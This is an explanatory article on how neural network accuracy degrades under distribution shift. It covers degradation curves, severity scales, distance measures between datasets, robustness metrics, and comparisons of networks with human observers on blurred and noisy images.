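# How neural network performance declines under distribution shift, and how people compare

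## What does it mean for a neural network to degrade gracefully?

A system degrades gracefully if its performance declines in proportion to the difficulty it meets, without collapsing suddenly when the difficulty increases slightly. For artificial neural networks, the difficulty usually lies in the inputs, such as an out-of-focus photograph, a voice on a bad line, or a sentence full of misspellings. Many measurements show average accuracy falling gradually as inputs move away from the examples a network learned from. Critics often describe networks as brittle instead, meaning that they work well on familiar inputs and fail as soon as the inputs change. People also get worse on blurred pictures and noisy speech, so part of the question is how their decline compares with that of networks.

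A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes the most common way to train one. Engineers collect a training set, which is a large number of example inputs paired with the outputs they want. They feed in an example, compare the network's output with the desired one, and adjust all the weights slightly to bring the two closer. After many rounds, the network may produce the right output for the training examples and for inputs it wasn't trained on. To check this, engineers hold back some examples as test data. The network's accuracy is the share of test examples it gets right.

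Such a test can establish only a limited amount because test data almost always come from the same pool as the training data, as Lohn (2020) points out in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*. Researchers call inputs from that pool in-distribution. The distribution is the source of the examples, including how often each sort turns up. Inputs from a different source are out-of-distribution, or OOD. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model learned from and those it meets in use. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), a survey of large image models, gives the example of a network trained on clean, sunny-day images that has to work in the rain. A high score on more sunny-day images is weak evidence that the network will perform well in the rain.

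### A dog, progressively blurred

Suppose a network has learned to sort photographs into sixteen categories, such as "dog", and we blur a sharp test photograph of a dog. The software replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, and averaging over a wider area makes the blur stronger. At the lowest setting the whiskers disappear. As the setting increases, the fur loses its texture, then the ears merge with the head, and at the highest setting the dog is a brown smudge on a green background. Blurring is a perturbation, a controlled change to an input, and the setting is its severity. Lohn shows a picture of a dog under perturbations like this and notes that the dog is an easy case because it fills the frame. Blur would have mixed a smaller dog into its background, so the same severity can degrade one picture much more than another.

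Through all of this the right answer stays the same. The University of Pennsylvania's *Distribution shift* notes give the exact version. Write x for an input and y for its label. The probability of meeting a given pair splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

The factor p(x) is how often the input occurs, and p(y|x) is how probable each label is given the input. In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. For example, smeared pictures may appear where there were only sharp ones before, but a picture of a dog should still be labeled "dog". In concept shift, p(y|x) changes, so the same input has a new right answer. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, notes that diagnostic criteria for mental illness and job titles change over time, and that the names of soft drinks vary across the United States. Concept shift sounds odd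 for animals, as the chapter acknowledges in the case of cats.

The vocabulary is not quite settled. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses "concept/semantic shift" for new classes that appear at test time, such as an otter shown to a network that has no category for otters. Covariate shift is the useful case for testing perception, because it would be unfair to fault a network for missing a change of definition that its training data never contained.

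A strong enough blur removes the information that distinguishes a dog from a cat, and then no observer can do better than guess, even though the image still has a label. Lohn makes the related point that inputs carrying less information will naturally produce more errors, so the question is how quickly performance falls. This is one good reason to compare networks with people. If people still recognise the dog, the image must still contain enough information to identify it, and a network that gets it wrong has failed at a task that was possible.

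A network is either right or wrong about a single picture, so as one photograph of a dog is blurred further, its answers may well switch abruptly from right to wrong. Across a thousand photographs, these switches come at different severities, so average accuracy can fall gradually. A plot of accuracy against severity is called a degradation curve. Here are the curves of two imaginary networks, each choosing among sixteen equally common categories. Guessing would be right 1 time in 16, or about 6%, which is the chance level.

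| Blur severity | 0 (sharp) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope network | 90% | 78% | 65% | 51% | 37% | 24% |
| Cliff network | 90% | 89% | 89% | 88% | 7% | 6% |

Of the two networks, only the slope network degrades gracefully. The cliff network is still more accurate at severities 1, 2 and 3, and has the higher mean accuracy over the whole scale, 61.5% against 57.5%. It is the better choice for a camera whose images never degrade beyond severity 3. However, an engineer who stopped testing at severity 3 could not predict the cliff network's drop at severity 4 from those results, whereas the slope network's accuracy at each severity is a fair guide to its accuracy at the next.

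"Graceful" describes the shape of a curve, and a graceful decline can still be large. In *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026), a classifier of pet photographs fell from 87.6% on clean images to 25.9% at the highest blur severity. The paper uses the word "collapses", which is fair for the size of the drop, but these two figures don't show whether performance fell gradually or abruptly as blur increased.

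### Three uses of one phrase

The phrase "graceful degradation" predates the debate about blurred photographs, and writers have used it to mean at least three things: tolerance of damage, tolerance of degraded inputs, and safe fallback.

In the connectionist research of the 1980s, which modelled the mind with networks of simple units, graceful degradation referred mainly to damage. In *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the movement's founding text, Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) observed that performance gradually deteriorates as more neurons in a region of the brain die, with "no single critical point where performance breaks down". The loss is roughly as large as the damage. They held that their models naturally behave the same way, unlike symbolic programs, which follow long sequences of explicit instructions. If one instruction stops working, every process that needs it fails.

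A toy calculation shows how performance can decline in proportion to the damage. If four input units feed one output unit, and each connection contributes 0.25 towards the correct output of 1, cutting one connection reduces the output to 0.75 and cutting two reduces it to 0.5. The output gets weaker but keeps the same sign, because each connection supplies only part of it.

Researchers still use the phrase this way. *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation The NeuroComp Project* (2025) defines graceful degradation as performance that decreases gradually as failures accumulate, "without abrupt collapse". The paper argues that dropout, a training method that switches off randomly chosen units, gives a network this property. Its network runs on small microcontrollers linked by Wi-Fi, where losing a unit is a practical concern.

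Tolerating degraded inputs is different from tolerating damage to the network itself. A network could in principle keep its accuracy after losing a tenth of its units and still do badly in fog, if its training images contained no fog. The two are easy to confuse because a missing input has exactly the same effect as a cut connection in the toy calculation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions noisy input and destroyed units in a single sentence. Critics who call today's networks brittle generally mean that they tolerate degraded inputs poorly. A degradation curve of accuracy against blur measures this kind of tolerance.

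Engineers also speak of graceful degradation when a failing system gives up some functions to protect others. In cars, according to *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems* (2023), this means stopping less important applications to keep more important ones running. Dymond (2021), in *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields*, applies a version of this idea to machine learning, where the inputs degrade and the aim is to limit the drop in performance as data move further from the training distribution. Dymond is less concerned with the errors themselves than with the high confidence networks tend to have in wrong answers on unfamiliar data. A model that degrades gracefully should therefore detect when it is uncertain, and that uncertainty should lead to a sensible response.

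Dymond's example is a drone that surveys a coastline after a tsunami. When the scenes below are unlike its training images, the drone could signal its uncertainty and recommend that a person catalogue the area by hand. It could also give a coarser answer, reporting that land is flooded without identifying the type of land. Dymond calls these approaches passive because the model does not change. In active approaches, the model updates or retrains on additional information, such as labels from an operator.

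A network whose accuracy declines gradually does not necessarily fail safely. At severity 3, the slope network in the table gets 49% of its pictures wrong, and if it reports 99% confidence in every answer, its user cannot tell which answers are wrong. A cliff network with a reliable alarm at severity 4 might be safer, but only if there is a safe fallback. Lohn observes, for example, that a car without a steering wheel cannot hand control to a sleeping passenger.

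### The charge of brittleness, and Lohn's reply

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes connectionism as promising an escape from the brittleness of symbolic rules, because noise or lost circuitry typically makes a classical computer fail, whereas a neural network still responds appropriately, though somewhat less accurately. By 2020, writers in the scientific and general press were calling deep networks, the many-layered kind behind modern image and speech recognition, brittle too.

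According to Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, calling a component brittle implies that it works very well within some bounds and that it breaks easily outside them. Lohn doubted both claims about deep networks.

Lohn argued that even on in-distribution data, the most celebrated systems fail orders of magnitude more often than certifiers of safety-critical equipment usually allow. On this view, networks are unreliable by the standards of aviation or nuclear power even without distribution shift.

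Lohn disputed the second claim, arguing that performance declines only gradually as inputs move out of distribution, at a rate "sometimes comparable to humans". The evidence was a test of five image classifiers on artificially degraded photographs and another group's published error rates for a speech recogniser and human listeners. Lohn acknowledged that some of the image curves fell more suddenly than others, and that ranking the networks' brittleness against that of people would need a large human evaluation, since no people took part in the image test. For images, Lohn therefore concluded only that the networks' decline is not starkly different from the human one.

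Lohn also treated deliberate attack as a partly separate problem. Draining a car's brake fluid is easy, but nobody calls cars brittle for that reason, and snow isn't designed to confuse a classifier. This distinction is sensible for certification, but it narrows the thesis considerably. An attacker looks for tiny changes that will make a network fail, and those are the changes most likely to cause an abrupt drop in performance. A finding of gradual decline under snow or blur therefore does not apply to attacks.

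Lohn's thesis therefore contains several claims that need separate tests. One is that performance declines gradually, and tests need to establish which networks and shifts this holds for. Software can increase blur in measured steps, but a new hospital or a new city offers no such scale. *From Phase Transition to Systemic Failure* (2026) studied graph neural networks, which process items and the links between them, and reported "collapse-like failures" under extreme shift, with squared errors 48 to 316 times their normal size. This finding doesn't necessarily contradict Lohn, because it comes from comparing a normal condition with an extreme one. It establishes a very large loss, but only measurements at intermediate severities could show how that loss built up.

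The comparison with people needs its own evidence. People and networks have to receive the same inputs under conditions that favour neither, and the word "sometimes" has to be replaced by a list of the perturbations for which the comparison holds. Even with closely matched accuracy, two observers who each get 60% of the pictures right may be getting quite different pictures wrong. If networks do decline gradually and in a similar way to people, Lohn's first doubt still remains. A gradual decline gives an engineer more warning than a sudden one, but it doesn't lower the failure rate where accuracy is highest.

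## How are the size of a shift and the loss of accuracy measured?

The horizontal axis of the slope and cliff networks' degradation curves showed severity from 0 to 5. In a real experiment, researchers have to decide how big each step of severity is and what counts as a loss of accuracy, and these decisions affect whether a curve looks gradual.

### Severity levels

The best-known severity scale comes from ImageNet-C, a test set that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They took photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images, and applied 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog, snow and JPEG compression. Each corruption has five preset severity levels, so there are 75 damaged versions of each photograph.

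The same severity level can be harder with one corruption than with another. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer image models, reports results for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. CLIP's accuracy dropped visibly starting at level 3 for Gaussian noise, but only at level 4 for shot noise, the grain of dimly lit photographs. The benchmark leaves out level 5 because corruption that severe often hides the object completely.

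Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* that the same increase in brightness makes objects harder to see in a bright picture but easier to see in a dark one. They therefore measure the damage to each image instead of the setting that caused it. Their scale is one minus "visual information fidelity", an estimate of how much of the original's visual information survives. It runs from 0 for an untouched image to 1 for an image with none of that information left.

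By this measure, the five levels of ImageNet-C cover only 33% to 59% of the possible range, depending on the corruption. For Gaussian noise, they include almost nothing below 0.5, so the test starts after about half the visual information is lost. The missing range can change which network looks better. One network did better than a closely related one on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but worse when Shen and colleagues tested the whole range. Their scale works only for changes to pixel values, so it can't measure rotation.

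Lohn applied ten manipulations at ten levels each and set the maximum of each separately. For example, Gaussian blur went up to a standard deviation of 10 pixels, and salt-and-pepper noise up to a probability of 0.3. Most scales ended where the damage was substantial but not entirely debilitating for a human viewer. Salt-and-pepper and speckle noise were harder for the networks than for people, so Lohn ended their scales earlier. The maximum level, at the right-hand edge of Lohn's graphs, is therefore not equally difficult for every manipulation.

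### Distances between datasets

For a shift without a severity setting, such as a move to a new hospital, researchers can compare a sample of the old inputs with a sample of the new ones. They usually run both samples through a neural network and record each input's features, the list of numbers the network uses to represent it. Each list gives the coordinates of a point, and several formulas measure the distance between the two samples' sets of points.

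The Fréchet distance compares the centres and spreads of the clouds. For a single feature with mean m and standard deviation s, it is

(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

If the feature is brightness, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the old images and mean 3 and standard deviation 2 in the new ones, the distance is (3 − 0)² + (2 − 1)² = 10. The full formula, which appears in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026), also accounts for how the features vary together. The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, is this calculation applied to the features of an image network, originally Inception.

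The Fréchet distance uses only means and spreads, so it can miss a difference in shape between two distributions. Suppose the brightness of the old images follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while half the new images have brightness −1 and half have +1. The new images have the same mean and standard deviation as the old ones, so the distance is zero.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, can detect that difference. It requires a kernel, a function k that gives a high value to similar inputs and a low value to dissimilar ones. With x and x′ drawn from the old data and y and y′ from the new,

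MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

In words, it is the average similarity within the first dataset, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between the two. If both datasets come from the same source, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. With a suitable kernel, the result is zero only in that case.

The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that the points in one cloud must move to match the other, under the plan that makes this average smallest (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025, *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*). If the new images are the old ones with 3 units of brightness added, the Wasserstein distance is 3.

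The Mahalanobis distance is how many standard deviations a point is from the centre of a cloud of data points, adjusted for correlations between features. It is large for a person who is 190 cm tall and weighs 50 kg, because that combination is rare even though neither the height nor the weight is extreme.

These distances are hard to interpret on their own, so researchers compare them with the distance between two samples from the same source. *VIBE* (2025), a benchmark for software that searches large collections of such features, makes this comparison for search queries and the documents they should find. In one of its datasets, the shift from documents to queries was about 95 times the same-source distance by MMD, 44 times by a version of Wasserstein and 14 times by Fréchet. Because the ratio depends on the measure, a claim that one dataset is "ten times further out" than another needs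 to say which measure was used.

The distance also depends on the training set. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for models trained on LAION, an enormous collection of pictures from the web. Many web pictures are already blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. The FID from LAION was about 40 to ImageNet-C and about 70 to the paper's own set of more artificial distortions. A blurred picture of a dog can therefore be out-of-distribution for a network trained only on clean photographs but not for one trained on web pictures.

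### Does a larger distance mean a larger loss?

The evidence suggests that these distances, which can be computed without labels, may not reliably predict the loss of accuracy. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested a tumour classifier on tissue images from five hospitals. Three hospitals that shared a type of scanner supplied the reference data, and the other two each had a different scanner. By both MMD and Wasserstein distance, the data from the two new hospitals was roughly 25 times as far from the reference data as samples of the reference data were from the whole reference set.

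At one of the new hospitals the classifier's AUC fell by about 0.25. (AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random tumour image a higher tumour score than a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5.) At the other hospital the AUC rose by 0.03 to 0.05. The hospital where the classifier improved was the more distant one by Mahalanobis distance, at about 270 times the reference, compared with 130 for the other. Guan and Zhou call input shift an "unsigned" measure because it registers any change in appearance, whether or not the change affects the classifier's accuracy. For example, a new stain colour may move every image a long way without bringing any of them closer to the boundary between tumour and healthy tissue.

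The result for text is similar. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) compared distances with the performance lost by detectors of AI-written text. The rank correlation was −0.369, so larger distances went with smaller losses if anything, and a correlation that strong would arise about 7% of the time by chance. The benchmark reports the same figure for the Wasserstein and Fréchet distances and treats the second as a cross-check, but the two are not independent. The calculation approximated both clouds as bell-shaped, which makes the Fréchet distance the square of the paper's Wasserstein distance, so the rankings are identical.

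Features can still help estimate accuracy if someone calibrates them for a particular classifier. *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020) transforms a labeled dataset in many ways, records the average features and the classifier's accuracy for each version, and fits a regression that predicts accuracy from the features. The regression then estimates accuracy on real datasets without labels, with promising results. Unlike a general-purpose distance, it reflects which changes hurt that classifier.

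Lohn suspected that certifiers might have to settle for grading shifts in words, from "In-Distribution" to "Very Far OOD", much as the car industry grades the severity of accidents. These grades are less precise than a Wasserstein distance, but given the hospital results, the extra precision may not be very useful.

### Elapsed time and human difficulty

For a system already in use, the simplest approach is to plot accuracy against time. Koebler and colleagues, for example, tracked a model on yearbook portraits from several decades. They define a shift as gradual in time if the Wasserstein distance between the data at each time step and the next stays below a stated bound. The definition does not constrain accuracy. When they rotated a simple two-class dataset by 2 degrees per step, accuracy began to fall faster partway through, even though the steps were equal.

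Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, built a scale from human difficulty instead. They object that distortion settings are arbitrary and that a setting for blur has no common unit with a setting for noise. Their remedy is to ask how much each distortion hurts people. They convert each accuracy a to a logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), and calculate

score = (mean logit on distorted images − mean logit on clean images) / standard deviation of logits on clean images

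The measure uses the logit because human accuracies on clean images cluster just below 100%, and a standard deviation describes such a skewed distribution badly. After the conversion, the 28 clean accuracies in the data fit a bell curve with a mean of 2.14 and a standard deviation of 0.28. The divisor uses only clean images, so a distortion doesn't get a smaller score just because people vary widely on it.

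| Accuracy, if every participant scored the same | Logit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 89.5% (the clean average) | 2.14 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.10 | −3.7 |
| 50% | 0 | −7.6 |
| 6.25% (chance with 16 categories) | −2.71 | −17.3 |

The scale can place distortions that look very different at about the same level. For example, people found one setting each of blur, a filter that keeps mainly fine detail, and a warping effect about equally hard. Xu and colleagues sorted all their conditions into four groups by score. They exclude the most extreme group, in which people performed at chance, from comparisons between people and models because its images contain little or nothing to recognise.

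The scores on this scale depend on the participants, though. A group whose clean scores varied half as much would double every score on the scale. Each distorted condition also had only four participants. The scale can't show whether human accuracy declines gradually or drops suddenly as a distortion gets stronger, because each position on the axis is a level of human accuracy, which gives the human curve the same smooth shape for every distortion. A network's curve can still show whether its accuracy falls faster than people's.

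### Measures of lost performance

The simplest measures of performance under shift are accuracy on the shifted data and the drop from accuracy on clean inputs. The two can rank models differently. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is one point more accurate on the shifted data, but it has lost 14 points while the first has lost 5.

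Hendrycks and Dietterich defined a measure of each kind. Let E₁ to E₅ be a network's error rates at the five levels of a corruption and E₀ its error rate on clean images. Let A₀ to A₅ be the same figures for AlexNet, an older network that serves as a yardstick because some corruptions are harder than others. Then

corruption error = (E₁ + … + E₅) / (A₁ + … + A₅)

relative corruption error = [(E₁ − E₀) + … + (E₅ − E₀)] / [(A₁ − A₀) + … + (A₅ − A₀)]

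Averaging over the 15 corruptions gives the mean corruption error and the relative mean corruption error. Both are percentages, AlexNet scores 100 on each, and lower is better.

ResNet-50, a more modern network, had a mean corruption error of 76.7 and a relative one of 105.0. It made far fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its error rate rose slightly more between clean and corrupted images. On clean images, AlexNet got 43.5% wrong and ResNet-50 got 23.9% wrong. Suppose some corruption raises these error rates to averages of 80% and 62%. ResNet-50's corruption error is then 62/80, or about 78%. The increases are 36.5 and 38.1 points, so its relative corruption error is 38.1/36.5, or about 104%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two networks, and that most of the improvement came from better overall accuracy.

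The relative measure is better suited to testing a claim about graceful degradation, but the plain measure is more useful to someone who just wants the right answer on a foggy day. Xu and colleagues also object to dividing by AlexNet's errors, because this makes every network's score depend on AlexNet's quirks.

Effective robustness deals with clean accuracy in a different way, by asking what a model *should* score on the shifted data given its ordinary score. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models. For 78 standard ones, they plotted accuracy on the usual test set against accuracy on a shifted one and fitted a straight line, after converting both to logits. On ImageNetV2, which other researchers had made by collecting a new test set in the style of the original, the line fitted almost perfectly. Writing β for the accuracy that the line predicts,

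effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − β(accuracy on standard data)

An ordinary model has an effective robustness of about zero. Suppose the line predicts 66% accuracy on the shifted data for a model with 80% standard accuracy, and 78% for one with 90%. The two models in Taori and colleagues' example, which scored 75% and 76% on the shifted data, would then have effective robustness of +9 and −2 percentage points.

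High effective robustness does not by itself make a model useful. Networks trained on images that an attacker has deliberately altered had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on a test of small changes between video frames. But those based on ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than without this training. They had lost so much standard accuracy that the line predicted an even lower shifted accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore pair effective robustness with "relative robustness", the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention brings.

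Effective robustness suits natural shifts, where there is one old test set and one new one. When a test has several severities, researchers often borrow the psychometric curve from the study of human perception. A common form is

accuracy(x) = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(k(x − t)))

where x is severity and g is chance level. The threshold t is the severity at which accuracy is halfway between perfect and chance, or about 53% with sixteen categories. The slope k sets how abruptly accuracy falls around that point. Two networks can share a threshold of 3 and differ greatly in slope. With k = 1, accuracy is 75% at severity 2 and 31% at severity 4. With k = 6, it goes from almost 100% to about 6%. The threshold locates the trouble, and the slope comes closest to measuring gracefulness.

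Shen and colleagues instead fit a flexible curve and take the area under it, which is the average accuracy over their 0-to-1 severity scale. To compare a model with people, they take the area between the two curves where the human curve is higher, divide it by the total area under the human curve, and subtract the result from 1. A score of 1 means the model at least matches people at every severity. A second index measures how far the model's curve rises above the human curve. Some models do better than another model on one index and worse on the other, because they stay close to people under moderate noise and then drop steeply.

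Accuracy also doesn't measure how stable a network's answers are. Hendrycks and Dietterich made short sequences in which an image changes very slightly from frame to frame. When the image was gradually rescaled, the network ResNet-18 switched its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. Average accuracy could stay the same throughout such a sequence if as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

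### How an axis can create or remove a cliff

One of Lohn's manipulations covers part of the picture with a square. The horizontal axis shows the square's side length, up to 150 pixels. In an image 224 pixels across, a common input size, squares with sides of 50, 100 and 150 pixels cover about 5%, 20% and 45% of the area.

If a network lost exactly one point of accuracy for each 1% of the image covered, its decline would be a straight line when plotted against the area covered. When the same results are plotted against the side length of the covered square, accuracy falls by 5 points over the first 50 pixels, 15 over the next 50 and 25 over the last 50, so performance seems to hold fairly steady at first and then drop sharply. Lohn warned about this effect and didn't interpret the accelerating curve as brittleness.

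Lohn also scattered many small squares over the image, covering about the same total area at each step as the one large square. With the small squares, accuracy fell fastest at the start and then levelled off, and every network did worse than with the large square. Since the covered area was about the same in both tests, the difference must come from how the covering was arranged.

Stretching or squeezing the horizontal axis can make any continuous decline steeper or gentler. It cannot remove a jump, where accuracy falls abruptly at a single severity, but a jump is rarely distinguishable from a steep slope in an experiment with five levels. It also cannot change which of two observers did better at a given level, because both saw the same images. Comparisons between networks and people are therefore more reliable than statements about the shape of either curve alone.

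The scale of the vertical axis also affects how large a loss of accuracy looks. A fall from 99.9% to 99% is barely visible on a graph of accuracy, yet it means ten times as many errors. On a logit scale, that fall is slightly bigger than one from 90% to 50%. An engineer certifying a brake system would have good reason to prefer the logit scale, because even rare errors matter there.

Test designers sometimes choose the shape of the accuracy curve deliberately. Li and colleagues set the highest level of each LAION-C distortion so that either people or one particular vision model fell to chance, and chose the other levels so that accuracy would decline gradually. This is sensible, since a test on which everyone scores 100% or 6% (chance) reveals little about differences between models. But it means that a smooth average curve on LAION-C is partly a result of the design, and isn't independent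 evidence that networks degrade gracefully. A sharp fall by a model that wasn't used to set the levels would be more informative.

How the images are selected can produce the opposite effect. ImageNet-A, one of the test sets in Taori and colleagues' study, contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Models with lower standard accuracy than ResNet-50 score near chance on it, and scores climb steeply for models above that point. The bend occurs there because ResNet-50's errors determined which photographs were included.

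### What averaging over levels hides

Corruption error adds up the error rates at all five severity levels, so a steady decline and a collapse can get the same score. The cliff network does better than the slope network on both corruption error and relative corruption error, as it does on mean accuracy. Over severities 1 to 5, the slope network's error rates add up to 245 points and the cliff network's to 221. With the slope network as the baseline instead of AlexNet, the cliff network has a corruption error of 90% and a relative corruption error of 88%.

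Averages also include levels at which every observer is guessing, which makes good and bad networks look more alike. Xu and colleagues criticise earlier comparisons of people and models for pooling levels this way.

The ranking of methods can also change from one level of shift to the next. In *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added noise to handwritten digits in ten equal steps. They used many methods to train small networks on the clean digits and those with the lightest noise. At step 4, the best networks trained with a method called CAD had 94.1% accuracy, and the best trained with Mixup had 93.2%. Two steps later, the same CAD networks were at 58.6% and the Mixup networks at 69.2%, so someone who had tested only up to step 4 would have picked the wrong method for noisier conditions.

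Even ten levels may be too few to show how accuracy declines. In the same experiment, the accuracy of the best networks from standard training fell from 77.8% at step 4 to 47.7% at step 5, with no measurements in between.

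## Does accuracy fall gradually or suddenly as the shift grows?

When researchers degrade images in small, measured steps, average accuracy usually falls gradually, although most of the loss may come within a narrow range of severities. Accuracy changes less regularly under the shifts that occur in practice. A network moved to a new hospital can lose much of its accuracy or none of it, and a slow change over decades can have no effect for thirty years and then reduce accuracy a lot.

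### Lohn's ten manipulations

Lohn based the claim of gradual decline in images on a small experiment with 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. Besides the two tests with covering squares, Lohn applied three kinds of blur and three kinds of noise, and darkened and brightened the photographs. The networks VGG-16, VGG-19, Inception V3, Xception and ResNet-50 classified all the damaged photographs. Their training had included rotated, rescaled and recoloured pictures, but Lohn did nothing to prepare them for these manipulations.

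The shape of the decline depended on the manipulation. Under Gaussian blur, accuracy fell in a roughly straight line and then levelled off far above chance, which is 0.1% for ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Under most other manipulations, it kept falling to lower values. Under darkening and brightening, the shape also depended on the network. The two VGG networks were comparably stable, whereas Inception did badly. Xception, a close relative of Inception, performed more like ResNet-50.

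Lohn judged these shapes by eye and did not measure how sudden the falls were. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary networks can keep some accuracy on images quite unlike their training data, but weaker evidence about how abruptly they lose the rest. All five networks are designs from the mid-2010s, so the result needs support from later work.

### Generated images with a measured shift

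Blur and noise are easy to adjust but rather artificial. Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, built a more realistic kind of shift that they could still increase in steps. They used an image generator, a model that turns a long list of random numbers into a picture. Lists that are close together produce similar pictures. They trained classifiers on pictures from one region of the space of possible lists, then tested them on pictures from regions that overlapped with it less and less. They define the intensity of the shift as

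intensity = 1 − (size of the overlap / size of the test region)

If a quarter of the test region lies outside the training region, the shift's intensity is 0.25. Friedman and Chowers created shifts by moving the test region, enlarging it, or spreading the lists further from the centre than in training. Spreading the lists seemed to reduce performance the most.

The overlap is hard to measure in the pictures themselves, so they also computed the average distance from each test picture to the nearest training picture. The loss of accuracy grew mostly linearly with this distance. The slope differed between networks and was shallower for those trained on randomly distorted copies of their pictures, though even these lost around 10 points. For one small network, doubling the number of training pictures from the same region made almost no difference, but training on pictures from the whole space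 removed the loss.

This is the closest match in the literature to a decline "in proportion to the shift", but there are two reasons for caution. The first is that averaging alone can produce a straight line. Suppose a network scores 90% everywhere in the training region and 60% everywhere outside it. As the test region moves out of the training region, the network's average accuracy falls steadily from 90% to 60%, even though its accuracy drops abruptly at the edge.

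The second is that the pictures look much the same at different intensities, according to Friedman and Chowers, who treat the decline in accuracy as a sign of fragility. Even if a network's accuracy falls in exact proportion to a distance between pictures, it can still fall far too much for a change that a viewer would barely notice.

*CNS-Bench* (2025) applies a similar idea to named changes, such as snow, a painted look or a cartoon style, and increases the strength of each continuously. Larger models lost less accuracy on average. A classifier built from an image generator was less robust than an ordinary one. The benchmark also plots failure points, the strengths at which a classifier misclassifies images.

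### Newer models on damaged pictures

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested three vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, by blurring the pictures in twelve benchmarks step by step. On RePOPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% at the strongest blur, not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Accuracy was still 93.3% on the questions where the model's answer stayed the same throughout. The loss therefore came from questions on which the model changed its answer, and each change was abrupt.

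Some of the changes are improvements. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) separated the pictures that models got right when clean from those they got wrong. As the damage increased, the first group moved further from the right answer, while the second moved slightly towards it. The paper interprets this as instability rather than real correction, which seems right, since severe damage adds no information about the picture. An average curve shows only the net result of these gains and losses, so it can look smoother than the changes on individual pictures.

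*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) is designed to detect failures that averages can hide. Its 133 settings consist of 42 corruptions at three severities each and seven changes that are either on or off. For each model, it reports the share of settings that lower accuracy by more than a tenth of its clean value, and the largest single drop at the lowest severity. The second figure is a direct test of brittleness, because a brittle model should fail badly after some slight change.

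Whether accuracy falls gradually or suddenly seems to depend on the type of shift as well as the network. *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (2026) compares biological and artificial vision, and scores how abruptly accuracy fell in 285 combinations of a visual system and an experiment. It also measures κ, which summarises part of how each system trades compression against error. Systems with a higher κ lost accuracy more abruptly under noise, but more smoothly under other manipulations of the image. How a system's accuracy falls under noise may therefore be a poor guide to how it falls under, say, reduced contrast.

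### A cliff in noisy digits?

The best-known evidence for sudden failure comes from Li and colleagues' experiment with noisy handwritten digits. The noise was a random amount added to each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Its standard deviation rose by 0.08 per level, from 0 at level 0 to 0.8 at level 10, so the noise at level 4 was four times as strong as the strongest noise in the networks' training.

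Besides small networks, Li and colleagues trained ResNet-50s, which have about 70 times as many weights. They used standard training, which just minimises the average error on the training examples, and many methods intended to make networks more robust. These are the results for standard training and two of the other methods:

| Training method (ResNet-50) | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
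| Standard | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| Spectral decoupling | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |
| VREx | 64.6% | 32.1% | 17.4% |

A network with standard training was almost perfect at noise level 4 but got nearly half the digits wrong at level 6. Li and colleagues conclude that robustness can be "quite brittle", since a slight increase in noise may severely reduce accuracy.

The way Li and colleagues chose the networks makes the fall look somewhat larger than it would be for a typical network. They trained 20 versions with each method, varying the starting weights and settings, and each row of the table averages the three that did best at level 4. Any advantage specific to level 4 would not carry over to level 5. They note that the drops can be more drastic among networks picked this way than among those picked for how well they did at their worst level.

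Chance in the choice of test images explains almost none of the effect. Each level had 10,000 images, so at 97.4% accuracy, chance would typically move a score by less than 0.2 points. Differences between the networks matter more. The three chosen networks looked interchangeable at level 4, where their scores varied by only ±0.3 points, but at level 6 their scores varied by ±14.6 points.

How much selection inflated the fall depends on the 17 networks left out of the average. If all 20 had averaged 93% at level 4 and 82% at level 5, for example, the typical fall would be 11 points, and selection would have added 2.4 points to it. Regardless, the three chosen networks did fall by 13 points and then by 29, although selection limits what this shows about other networks.

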